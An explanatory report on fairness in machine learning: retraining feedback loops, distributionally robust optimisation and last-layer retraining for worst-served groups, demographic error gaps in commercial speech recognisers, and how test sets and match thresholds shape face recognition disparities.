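The share of a group who stay falls as the group's error rises. In the one-number example, suppose this share is 1 minus the error, and 900 new people from A and 100 from B arrive every round. The developer resets the number each round to minimise the average error.

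| Round | B's share of users | Error in A | Error in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 6.2% | 0.004 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 4.1% | 0.002 | 0.92 |

If this continues, B's share falls towards zero, although one new user in ten still belongs to B. A developer who watched only the average error would see steady improvement.

An imbalance can develop even when the groups start out equal. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups of the same size. A single rule worked well for both, but the best rule for either group alone was right only half the time for the other. Small random differences made one group shrink slightly, the retrained model moved towards the larger group, and the imbalance grew. In most runs, the model's accuracy for the shrinking group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds.

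*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) calls this a "sampling feedback loop" and gives the example of non-native speakers who abandon a product that works poorly for them. The loop depends on how strongly people react to errors and whether they have an alternative. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) proves that repeated retraining can reach a stable state despite strong feedback if some stable signal remains in the data and the developer suitably constrains the model. But that state may serve only the majority, as in the one-number example.

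### Protecting groups without labels

A developer often doesn't know which group each user belongs to, and so can't measure the worst-group error. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore proposed an objective that uses only the errors of individual users. The developer chooses α, the share of users in the smallest group to be protected. The objective is the highest weighted average error that can be reached by changing how much each user counts, within a limit set by α. This limit allows all the weight to go to any one group at least that large, so the objective is never lower than the worst-group error.

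This is an example of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which means training a model for the least favourable mix of data within some range. The calculation is simpler than the definition suggests, because the objective equals the lowest value, over all cut-offs η, of:

η + C × √(average of (error − η)²), where C = √(2(1/α − 1)² + 1)

Errors below the cut-off count as zero in the average. With a cut-off of 0.5, users with errors of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 contribute 0, 0.04 and 0.16. Training then concentrates on the users with the largest errors, whoever they are. In the simulation with two equal groups, this objective kept accuracy at about 80% in the group that the model had stopped fitting under ordinary training.

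The researchers also tested the objective on people, using an autocomplete system for tweets. They trained simple language models on 366,361 tweets, varying the proportion in African-American English from 10% to 90%. They then recruited 1,000 online workers to each retype ten tweets, in either African-American or Standard American English, using one of the systems. The workers rated their satisfaction out of 5 and said whether they would keep using the system.

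Hashimoto and colleagues fed these answers into the update rule to estimate what would happen over time. The robust objective raised median satisfaction for the minority dialect from 3.7 to 4.0 and the share who would stay from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for Standard American English. Satisfaction ended up higher for the minority dialect, apparently because workers especially liked a system that could complete slang.

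This experiment gives reasonable evidence that the training objective affects how useful people find a system. It is weaker evidence for the feedback loop, because the workers only said what they would do, and the researchers simulated the later rounds. The workers were also copying an assigned dialect, which may not have been their own.

The objective has a more basic weakness, because it gives extra weight to large errors even when they come from wrong labels or malicious users rather than from neglect of a group. Hashimoto and colleagues say their method is unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans and admissions, where the people with the largest errors may not be the ones who have suffered discrimination.

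### Group distributionally robust optimisation

If the training data do record each example's group, the developer can target the worst-served group directly. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) developed an efficient way to do this, called group DRO. Each group has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Training repeats three steps:

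1. Draw an example and measure the model's error on it.
2. Increase the weight of the example's group by a factor that grows exponentially with the error, then rescale all the weights so that they again add up to 1.
3. Adjust the model to reduce the error, making a larger adjustment if the group's weight is high.

A group with large errors gains weight until the model improves on it. The procedure takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

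Sagawa and colleagues tested it on tasks where a shortcut works for most examples. For Waterbirds, they pasted photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, usually putting waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. CelebA contains 162,770 training photographs of celebrities, and the task was to tell blond hair from dark hair. Most of the blond people were women, and only 1,387 photographs showed blond men. A model can get most examples right by using the background or the person's gender, but it will then fail on the exceptions.

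The table gives accuracy on new images from the worst-served group. Regularisation means limiting how closely a model can fit its training data, here either by penalising large values inside the network or by stopping training early.

| Regularisation | Waterbirds, average objective | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, average objective | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
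| Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

With standard regularisation, group DRO made no difference on CelebA. On Waterbirds it gained 17 points, although Sagawa and colleagues say the method brings no improvement in this setting. Strong regularisation made it far more effective on both tasks. But the same regularisation made models trained for average error perform worse on the smallest groups, so regularisation alone does not solve the problem.

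### Why large networks gain little without regularisation

A large network can fit every training example, including the 56 waterbirds on land. The average and worst-group training errors are then both close to zero. Switching from one objective to the other therefore leaves the network almost nothing to correct, even though it still fails on new waterbirds on land.

Such a network has memorised the exceptions. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) argue that training favours solutions that require less memorising. The background gives the right answer for 95% of the Waterbirds images, so a network that relies on it has only about 240 exceptions to memorise. A network that learns to recognise the birds themselves may be left with a larger number of difficult cases.

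Networks of different sizes were trained on CelebA, with each group given the same total weight. The smallest network misclassified 25.6% of the worst-served group, while networks large enough to fit every training image misclassified more than 60%, even though their average error was lower. In simulations where all the groups were the same size, making the model larger no longer increased the worst-served group's error. The harm therefore comes from the combination of a large model, a shortcut that works for most examples, and groups of unequal size.

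When a network can no longer fit all the training data, minimising average error leaves the smallest group poorly fitted, which explains the 6.7% accuracy in the table. Group DRO instead requires a pattern that works for every group.

### What the worst-served group's gain costs

After further tuning, Sagawa and colleagues reported these results from the 2019 experiments. The results include a third task, MultiNLI, in which a model judges whether one sentence contradicts another. Words such as "never" are misleading clues in this task.

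| Task | Average accuracy, average objective | Average accuracy, group DRO | Worst-group accuracy, average objective | Worst-group accuracy, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% | 93.5% | 63.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% | 92.9% | 47.8% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

On CelebA, group DRO raised accuracy for the worst-served group, blond men, by 41 points and lowered average accuracy by 2 points. Blond men make up less than 1% of the photographs. If the test set has the same mix, group DRO correctly classified about 3 or 4 more blond men per 1,000 photographs, and about 24 fewer other people. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad it is for errors to fall mostly on one group, much as in the one-number example.

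### Simpler methods that do about as well

A developer could instead give each group equal weight from the start. In the one-number example this also gives 0.5, but the two approaches differ if one group is harder to predict. Suppose random variation adds 0.3 to the error in B, whatever number is chosen. Equal weights still give 0.5, with errors of 0.25 in A and 0.55 in B. Group DRO, which minimises the worst-group error, gives 0.65, with an error of about 0.42 in both groups. It therefore raises the error in A to offset an error in B that no choice of number could remove.

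In Sagawa and colleagues' tests, weighting the groups equally did nearly as well as group DRO on Waterbirds (88.0%) and somewhat worse on CelebA (83.3%). On MultiNLI it scored 64.8%, worse than ordinary training, apparently because the model overemphasised the rarest group.

Another approach is to discard examples until every group is the same size, which on Waterbirds leaves 224 of 4,795 images. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that this still performed nearly as well as group DRO and trained seven times faster. With equal groups, half of the waterbirds are on land, so the background no longer predicts the type of bird and a large network cannot use it as a shortcut.

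*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports that neural networks trained in the ordinary way on Waterbirds classified about 73.8% of the worst-served group correctly. This rose to 93.7% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. A network's earlier layers turn an image into a list of features, and its last layer weighs these features to reach an answer. The earlier layers had learned to recognise the birds, but the last layer gave too much weight to the background.

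Their method, deep feature reweighting, trains the network normally, discards the last layer, and trains a new one on a small dataset with equal numbers from each group. Training the new layer takes minutes on a single processor. The next table compares the worst-group accuracy in the two studies. In CivilComments, the fourth task, the model classifies online comments as toxic or not, and the groups depend on whether a comment mentions identities such as being Black, Muslim or female. The studies used different settings, so results are best compared within the same year.

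| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (2021) | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Equal-sized groups (2021) | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO (2021) | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% |
| Ordinary training (2022) | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| New last layer (2022) | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Group DRO (2022) | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

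Group DRO has a clear advantage only on MultiNLI. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that this is because negation words affect only a small part of that dataset, so discarding most of the examples hurts more than removing the shortcut helps.

Ordinary training also did much better in 2021 than in the other tests. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random settings for each method and kept the version with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set, a separate set of examples for comparing models. When they chose by average accuracy, every method lost between 10 and 24 points of worst-group accuracy. Averaged over the four tasks, group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 80.5% to 65.6%, below the 73.5% that ordinary training reached when they chose by worst-group accuracy. The metric used to select a finished model can therefore matter more than the objective used to train it.

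### Why retraining the last layer works

*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) describes last-layer retraining as the state-of-the-art approach to helping the worst-served group. Researchers had called some versions a "free lunch" because they seemed to work even without group labels. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They separately varied the balance of groups in the original training data and in the data used to retrain the last layer. Retraining brought significant gains only when the retraining data was better balanced than the original data.

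The versions of last-layer retraining without group labels balance the groups indirectly, for example by giving more weight to examples that the original network got wrong. Last-layer retraining is therefore mostly a way to rebalance the data with little computation. It still has a practical advantage, because a developer needs group labels for only a small part of the data.

Choosing the right weights is harder when that part is very small. In *Thumb on the Scale*, Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025) study a simplified case with two classes, one of which makes up 20% of the examples. The usual rule is to count each example from the smaller class four times, since the other class is four times as common. With five examples for every feature in the last layer, the weight that equalises the two classes' errors is 7. With fewer than 2.5 examples per feature, no weight can equalise them.

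Retraining also cannot supply features that the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues found in simple image tests that a network sometimes failed to learn a difficult feature when an easy shortcut worked for every training example. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied the method to medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that it can help the worst-served group but leaves models vulnerable to misleading shortcuts.

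### Finding groups that nobody has labelled

Many methods are designed to identify neglected groups from a model's mistakes. "Just train twice", for instance, trains a model briefly, collects the examples it gets wrong, and trains a second model on data in which those examples appear more often. The idea is that a model learns the shortcut first, so its early mistakes will mostly be exceptions to it.

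Garg and colleagues calculate that if the shortcut is right for 95% of examples and the early model follows it 98% of the time, exceptions make up 72% of the model's mistakes, though they are only 5% of the data. Their own method sorts examples into "easy" and "hard" branches in this way and keeps the branches in the finished model, so that a user can see which one each new case falls into. The hard branches captured 73% of the blond men in CelebA and 82% of one minority group of birds, but only 47% of a minority group in a set of skin images. The sorting also depends on correct labels, because a correct prediction on a mislabelled example is counted as a mistake.

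The gains from methods that don't use group labels vary between studies. In Idrissi and colleagues' tests, Just Train Twice matched ordinary training on Waterbirds and did 4 points worse on CelebA. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 64.9% for ordinary training, 73.1% for a form of DRO without group labels, and 79.1% for a method that learns from the failures of a deliberately biased model. Methods with group labels usually reach roughly 90% on this task.

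*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tried to label groups automatically, but on some data sets it could not obtain labels good enough to use. Accurate labels did not guarantee success either. On artificial images of squares, where the automatic labels were almost identical to the true ones, last-layer retraining raised the average accuracy across groups only from 51.1% to 52.1%, and group DRO raised it to 61.3%. A method that needs no group labels reached 94.5%, so the task was solvable.

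Most of the evidence still comes from the same few tasks. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (October 2026) again uses Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, and many of the methods it compares rely on group labels in the validation set. Waterbirds and CelebA are favourable cases, because the bird or the hair is visible in the image and one good rule could work for every group. CivilComments is closer to a real service that affects minorities. In Kirichenko and colleagues' tests on CivilComments, last-layer retraining lowered average accuracy from 92.1% to 87.2% and raised worst-group accuracy from 55.6% to 70.1%, which still left about three in ten comments in the worst-served group misclassified.

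## Speech recognition and speakers whose speech is harder to transcribe

Speech recognisers turn recorded speech into text for voice assistants, captions and dictation, and some doctors use them to write up appointments. Developers usually judge them by their average error, so a recogniser can score well while serving a small group badly, as in the training experiments. Many people in these groups are also expensive to record, so a developer who wants the lowest average error has another reason to spend the money elsewhere.

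### What word error rate counts

The standard measure is word error rate (WER). A person first writes down what the speaker said. The developer then counts the errors in the recogniser's version against this reference transcript:

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words in the reference

Suppose a nurse says "she did not take the blue pills today" and the recogniser outputs "and she did take the blue pill today". It inserted "and", deleted "not" and substituted "pill" for "pills". Three errors for eight words spoken give a word error rate (WER) of 37.5%. Because insertions count as errors, the rate can exceed 100%.

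Each error adds 12.5 points to the word error rate (WER), even though losing "not" reverses the meaning and losing the plural hardly matters. Zheng, Phukon and colleagues (2025) give a real example in *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge*. The speaker said "how do you spell exercise". One recogniser wrote "how do you feel exercise", for a WER of 20%. Another wrote "how to spell exercise", which is easier to understand but has a WER of 40%. Such cases matter less over a whole test. Among 29 recognisers, WER agreed closely with a score for how much of the meaning was preserved.

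The result also depends on how the reference transcript is written. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) changed "aks" to "ask" in their references because no recogniser writes "aks". Without this change, a recogniser that correctly wrote "ask" would have been marked wrong. Grammar is harder to standardise. Speakers of African American English, a dialect with its own regular pronunciation and grammar, may say "he a pastor". If a recogniser writes "he's a pastor", that counts as one error in three words, though many readers would not mind.

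A similar choice is whether transcripts should keep "um", repeated words and half-finished words. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, compared six commercial recognisers on speech from people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. OpenAI's Whisper did better than Amazon's recogniser when the transcripts kept most of these features, but worse when the researchers removed them. All six people with aphasia who answered a question about which transcript they preferred chose the most heavily cleaned version.

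Finally, the average WER depends on which speakers are included in the test. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, examined the technical reports for 16 prominent recognisers and found that only 12 of the 61 evaluations used data meant to cover a range of accents. Evaluators also usually pool all the words in a test, so people who say less have less effect on the average. When Mei and colleagues gave every recording equal weight instead, the average WER rose by 4 to 9 percentage points.

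### Five commercial recognisers in 2020

Koenecke and colleagues tested speech recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 White speakers. The Black speakers lived in Washington, DC, in Rochester, New York, and in Princeville, a rural town in North Carolina. The White speakers lived in two parts of California. The researchers selected 2,141 snippets from each group, matched by the speaker's age and gender and the snippet's length.

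The average word error rate (WER) was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers. The difference was larger among the worst transcripts. If a WER above 50% makes a transcript unusable, 23% of the Black speakers' snippets had unusable transcripts, compared with 1.6% of the White speakers'.

The team then considered whether the cause was that Black speakers used words missing from the recognisers' vocabularies. But 98.7% of Black speakers' words appeared somewhere in the transcripts from Google's recogniser, compared with 98.6% of White speakers' words.

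Grammar was another possible cause. Recognisers use a language model, which predicts the next word from the words before it, to help work out what someone said. The companies had not released theirs, so the researchers used public ones such as GPT-2. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of reasonable next words at each point, so a lower figure means more predictable speech. With GPT-2, "he a pastor" had a much higher perplexity than "he's a pastor" (305 against 67). Overall, however, the Black speakers' words were easier to predict (45 against 55), perhaps because they used fewer different words.

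To test the effect of pronunciation, the researchers compared 206 short phrases that Black and White speakers of the same gender and similar age had said in identical words. Error rates were still about twice as high for Black speakers.

| Recogniser | Black speakers, all snippets | White speakers, all snippets | Black speakers, identical phrases | White speakers, identical phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
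| Microsoft (lowest WER) | 27% | 15% | 13% | 7% |
| Apple (highest WER) | 45% | 23% | 28% | 12% |
| Average of all five | 35% | 19% | 19% | 10% |

Koenecke and colleagues conclude that the errors came from how the recognisers processed the sound of the speech, and that the developers had probably used too few recordings of Black speakers in training. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is an inference because the researchers could not inspect the training data. Regional accents could also explain part of the gap, since all the White speakers were Californian. But errors rose with the number of dialect features in a snippet, and Black speakers in Rochester, who used the fewest, had a median WER of 20%, close to the 15% and 18% for White speakers in California.

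Grammar may matter more than the 2020 results suggest, because a comparison of identical phrases cannot detect errors caused by different grammar. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, tested five recognisers on 10,036 utterances from the same collection of interviews with Black speakers. Leaving out "is" or "are" raised an utterance's WER more than shortening "test" to "tes'", which mainly caused errors in the shortened word itself. When both features occurred together, their effects were additive.

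These errors also affect how people use the technology. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, found that recognition failures made African American users feel "othered". Mojarad and Tang note that people change how they speak to be understood. A company that monitors only its own service would therefore find fewer errors than it would if people spoke as they ordinarily do.

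### Invented sentences in Whisper transcripts

Some speech recognisers output sentences that nobody said. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) looked for such sentences in Whisper's transcripts of interviews with people with aphasia and a control group. They ran 13,140 short recordings through Whisper once in April 2023 and again in May. Invented text often changed between runs, so they looked for recordings where the two transcripts differed and contained extra words, then checked these by hand.

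The researchers confirmed that Whisper had invented text in 187 recordings, or 1.4%. This is probably an undercount, since the method misses anything Whisper invented identically both times it transcribed a recording. After one speaker described Cinderella dancing with the prince, Whisper added "Thank you for watching!" Other additions included violence, made-up names and false medical conditions. The researchers classed 38% of the affected transcripts as harmful.

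WER does little to reveal invented text. If a system adds an invented passage to one sentence in a hundred, and each passage is as long as the sentence it follows, the overall WER rises by only one percentage point. Readers may take the invented text for something the speaker really said, although they can often recognise ordinary mistakes from the context.

Whisper invented text in 1.7% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of the control group's. The researchers suggest that long pauses are partly responsible. Whisper writes its transcript piece by piece, using both the sound and the text it has already produced. During a pause, the sound provides little information, so the model may continue with plausible text that nobody said. On average, 41% of a recording contained no speech in the aphasia group, compared with 15% in the control group.

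The study's estimates support this explanation but suggest it is incomplete. In the statistical model, a difference in pauses of that size raises the odds of invented text by about 28%. Aphasia raises them by a further 44% even when pauses, the number of words and the speaker's background are the same, though this estimate is imprecise.

Recognisers from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two other companies invented nothing comparable on the same 187 recordings. This comparison favours them, because the researchers had chosen recordings on which Whisper failed. By December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, it invented text for only 12 of the 187. The problem had become much rarer but no more evenly distributed, since nine of the 12 recordings came from people with aphasia.

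Whisper also invented text outside these interviews. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which a later version, Whisper large-v3, wrote text for 40.3% of clips that contained no speech. Mei and colleagues cite reporting that a medical tool built on Whisper had transcribed more than seven million doctor visits. Developers can reduce the risk. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) describes a modified version of Whisper that invented no harmful text on the affected aphasia recordings, though it got stuck repeating text on ten of them.

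### Which gaps have narrowed

Speech recognisers now make far fewer errors on some kinds of speech that they used to transcribe badly. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested eight commercial services on people with dysarthria, in which a neurological condition weakens or disrupts control of the muscles used for speech. For mild dysarthria, the leading services had a word error rate of about 1 to 2%, close to their performance on typical speech. For severe dysarthria, every service had a word error rate above 51%. The difference is too large to dismiss, although the test included only two people with mild dysarthria and four with severe.

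The figures for children vary just as widely. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) reports one collection of recordings in which the WER was almost the same for children (15.0%) and adults (14.7%). In recordings from head-mounted cameras in American homes, however, it was 30 to 37% for adults and 21 to 111% for children, with the highest rates for the youngest.

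Whether the racial gap has narrowed depends on the measure. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine publicly available models on Americans reading the same set of sentences. Black speakers had the highest WER of any ethnic group in all nine. The table below shows two of the models.

| Model | Black speakers | White speakers | Difference | Ratio |
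|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-large-v3 | 10.25% | 9.42% | 0.8 points | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 8.45% | 2.79% | 5.7 points | 3.0 |

Whisper's accuracy is more equal across the two groups, but Qwen is more accurate for both. A Black user choosing on accuracy would choose Qwen, even though its developers have left much more of the possible improvement undone for Black speakers. The differences in percentage points are smaller than the 16 points in the 2020 study, but these speakers were reading sentences aloud, which is easier to transcribe than the interviews used in that study, so the figures do not show how much of the gap has closed.

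The evidence on accents is less encouraging. Metzger and colleagues ran 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings that the developers had not used for testing. In each set, they compared standard American or southern British English with the accent that had the highest average WER. The average gap ranged from 9 points for Irish English to 26 points for Vietnamese-accented English, and it shrank significantly over time in only two sets. A gradual improvement could be hard to detect with so few recognisers. The recognisers also came from different organisations with different aims, so the results do not show that any one company's products failed to improve.

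The available comparison for aphasia is older, based on transcripts from October 2023. Mei and colleagues found an average WER of 7% in the control group, 13% for people with fluent aphasia and 21% for those who struggle to produce words. An average over everyone with aphasia would have hidden the 21% figure. *STEAMROLLER* (2026) notes that silent blocks, stretched sounds and several kinds of repetition cause different difficulties, so a single figure for people who stammer can also be misleading.

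### Why this speech costs more to collect

A developer could reduce many of these errors with more recordings, but has little incentive to pay for them. Alsayegh and Masood put the number of people with dysarthria at about 170 per 100,000. If people with dysarthria supplied that share of the words in a test, cutting their WER from 18% to 8% would lower the overall WER by 0.017 percentage points.

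The recordings themselves are expensive to collect and transcribe. Zheng and colleagues describe the Speech Accessibility Project, in which the University of Illinois recruits people with speech impairments through patient organisations instead of collecting whatever audio is available online. The transcripts need unusual care because annotators mark words they had to guess and words they could not identify, and the challenge organisers provided versions with and without hesitations and corrections.

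Recording can also exhaust the speaker. For *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech* (2026), one person with dysarthria read aloud for 92 hours. The work took great effort and required long breaks, and the speaker said it would have been impossible without a tool for recording at home.

One person's recordings may also be of limited use to others. In the Speech Accessibility Project's test data, Whisper's WER for individual speakers with Parkinson's disease averaged 18%, with a standard deviation of 19 points. It transcribed some speakers well and others very poorly, despite their shared diagnosis.

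Developers can respond to this variation by training a separate model for each person. *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026) reports a WER of 12.4% on sentences its model was not trained on, good enough for the user to hold a conversation without constantly repeating himself. But personal models leave much of the work to the user. Google researchers point out in *Towards a Single ASR Model That Generalizes to Disordered Speech* (2024) that recording even a small sample can be hard for people whose condition affects their reading, movement, thinking or stamina.

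### What targeted recordings achieved

From 2008 to 2023, the largest suitable public collection of dysarthric English contained 22 hours of speech from 16 people. Over that period, the lowest error rates fell by a factor of three for dysarthric speech and by a factor of five for other speech, so the relative gap between the two error rates grew.

For a competition in 2025, the Speech Accessibility Project released about 415 hours of speech from 524 people with Parkinson's disease, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome, a stroke or ALS. The organisers tested the entries on speakers and sentences that were not in the training data. The baseline, Whisper-large-v2 with no extra training, had a WER of 17.82%. The winning team reached 8.11% with a different model, Parakeet. Another team started with Whisper-large-v2 and reduced its WER to 10.51%, a relative drop of 41%, which is a fairer comparison with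 the baseline. That team also used methods for removing invented text, so the new recordings may not account for the whole improvement.

Even with the recordings, ten of the 22 teams failed to beat the untrained baseline on WER. The five best entries reduced the average WER unevenly, from about 17% to 10% for people with Parkinson's disease and to 7% for people with ALS. People with Parkinson's disease supplied about three-quarters of the recordings, and the test included too few people with the other three conditions for the organisers to report separate results. The overall average can therefore hide how smaller groups fare, even in a project designed for neglected speakers.

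The project's collection has since grown to 959 speakers, according to *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026). A second competition followed in 2026. *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (2026) reports an error rate of 7.81% in that competition, compared with 15.26% for the baseline. These figures count wrong characters instead of wrong words, so they are not comparable with the earlier ones. In a separate analysis, the extra training removed the largest share of errors for the speakers who were hardest to understand.

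Targeted training also improves recognition of children's speech. *KIRA* (2026), which describes a system for checking children's reading, reports that Parakeet's WER on a public collection of child speech fell from 13.88% to 8.84% after training on child speech. For stammering, developers may be able to save money by generating synthetic recordings instead of collecting real ones. *Stuttering-Aware Automatic Speech Recognition for Indonesian Language* (2026) found that training Whisper on synthetic stammered speech reduced errors on both stammered and fluent speech.

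Training a recogniser on disordered speech need not make it less accurate for other speakers. The Google researchers added disordered speech to the training data for a general recogniser and found no loss of accuracy for typical speakers. *Speech Recognition With LLMs Adapted to Disordered Speech Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly reports little loss on standard speech after training on a mixture of 30% disordered and 70% standard speech. This fits the earlier one-number example, since a recogniser can usually detect that someone's speech is unusual and learn to treat it differently.

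### Whether a larger general model is enough

The case for waiting is that larger models have reduced errors for nearly everyone. In the Speech Accessibility Project's test, without the targeted training, a small version of Whisper had a word error rate of 31.08% and Whisper-large-v2 had one of 17.82%. Ginjala and colleagues found that a larger Qwen model was more accurate than a smaller one, and that its accuracy varied less across accents and ethnic groups.

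But progress has not been steady. Whisper-large-v3 had a WER of 22.81% on the project's test, five points worse than its predecessor, large-v2. On Indian-accented English, Ginjala and colleagues measured a WER of 17.6% for the small version of Whisper, 13.2% for the medium version and 19.0% for large-v3. About half of large-v3's errors were extra words, including repeated phrases and invented content. In one test by Metzger and colleagues, the WER on an African accent rose by 65 points between two successive recognisers from different companies.

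A larger model can also lower the average error rate without reducing the extra errors that some speakers face. Mojarad and Tang found that larger or better-trained versions of the same recogniser made fewer errors overall, but the extra errors associated with features of African American English did not consistently decrease. In the *KIRA* experiment, a model with roughly twice as many parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) as another had a WER only 0.11 points lower after both had trained on child speech. The developers concluded that they were short of data, not model capacity.

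General language models have not yet overcome this problem. Alsayegh and Masood found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which can use context to guess unclear words, did no better on severe dysarthria than ordinary recognisers. Newer models have since replaced both, so the WER of more than 51% may be out of date. The competition team that cut Whisper-large-v2's errors by 41% trained on only about 290 hours of audio from the Speech Accessibility Project, compared with the 680,000 hours OpenAI used to train the original model.

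## Face recognition and the choice of test set and match threshold

Face recognition software does at least two jobs. Gender classifiers guess whether a photograph shows a man or a woman, and face matchers compare a photograph with a database to identify the person. Early gender classifiers looked accurate partly because most faces in the usual tests had light skin. A balanced test set solves only part of the problem with face matching, because somebody still has to decide how similar two faces must be before the software reports a match. British police chose a setting that produced more leads rather than one that treated groups more equally.

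### How a test set hid errors in gender classification

Developers often measure accuracy on shared collections of photographs called benchmarks. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) sorted the people in two benchmarks by skin type, using a dermatological scale. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience.

Suppose a classifier gets 1% of lighter-skinned faces wrong and 21% of darker-skinned faces. Its average error is 3.8% on a test set with Adience's mix, and 11% on one with equal numbers of lighter and darker faces. A developer who saw only the first result would have little reason to look for a problem.

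Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced test set from photographs of members of parliament in African and northern European countries, with similar numbers of men and women, and of lighter and darker faces. They used it to test products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. All three made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women and very few on lighter-skinned men.

Balancing the test set would not have shown the full disparity without separate results for each combination of skin type and sex. If a classifier gets 31% of darker-skinned women wrong and 1% of everyone else, its average error on four equal groups is 8.5%. The error is 16% for all women and also 16% for all darker-skinned people, so an auditor who checked sex and skin type separately would find no error rate above 16%, about half the rate for darker-skinned women.

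Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies from the first audit had released new versions, and their errors on darker-skinned women had fallen sharply. Products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, still had large gaps. This contrast suggests that public criticism pushed the named companies to act, although two audits cannot rule out other reasons. The improvement also suggests that much of the original gap was avoidable.

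### One threshold, different false-match rates

A face matcher gives each pair of photographs a similarity score. In a search, it compares a photograph of an unknown person, called the probe, with every photograph in a database and lists the candidates with the highest scores. If there is a match threshold, the matcher lists only candidates who score above it.

A search can go wrong in two ways. A false positive, or false match, occurs when the person is not in the database but the software returns somebody else. A false negative occurs when the person is in the database but the software does not return them. Raising the threshold reduces false positives and increases false negatives.

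Tests of the software that British police use show how much the result can depend on the threshold. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested version 5.5 of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID, which searches the Police National Database. Researchers photographed 401 volunteers recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets, then searched for them in a set of about 180,000 police custody photographs that contained equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women.

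When the volunteer was in the database and there was no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. By that measure, it served every group almost perfectly. But without a threshold, the software also returns someone when the right person is not in the database, so the laboratory ran another 3,914 searches to test this case. The next table gives the share of these searches that produced a false match, along with the hit rate, which is the share of searches for people in the database that found them.

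| Group | False matches at 0.7 | False matches at 0.8 | False matches at 0.9 | Hit rate at 0.8 | Hit rate at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 8.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 98.8% | 90.5% |
| White women | 14.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 98.6% | 92.1% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 5.3% | 0.0% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Asian women | 48.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 99.2% | 96.9% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 98.9% | 83.0% |
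| Black women | 71.6% | 9.9% | 0.0% | 99.4% | 90.1% |
| Everyone | 32.6% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 99.0% | 91.9% |

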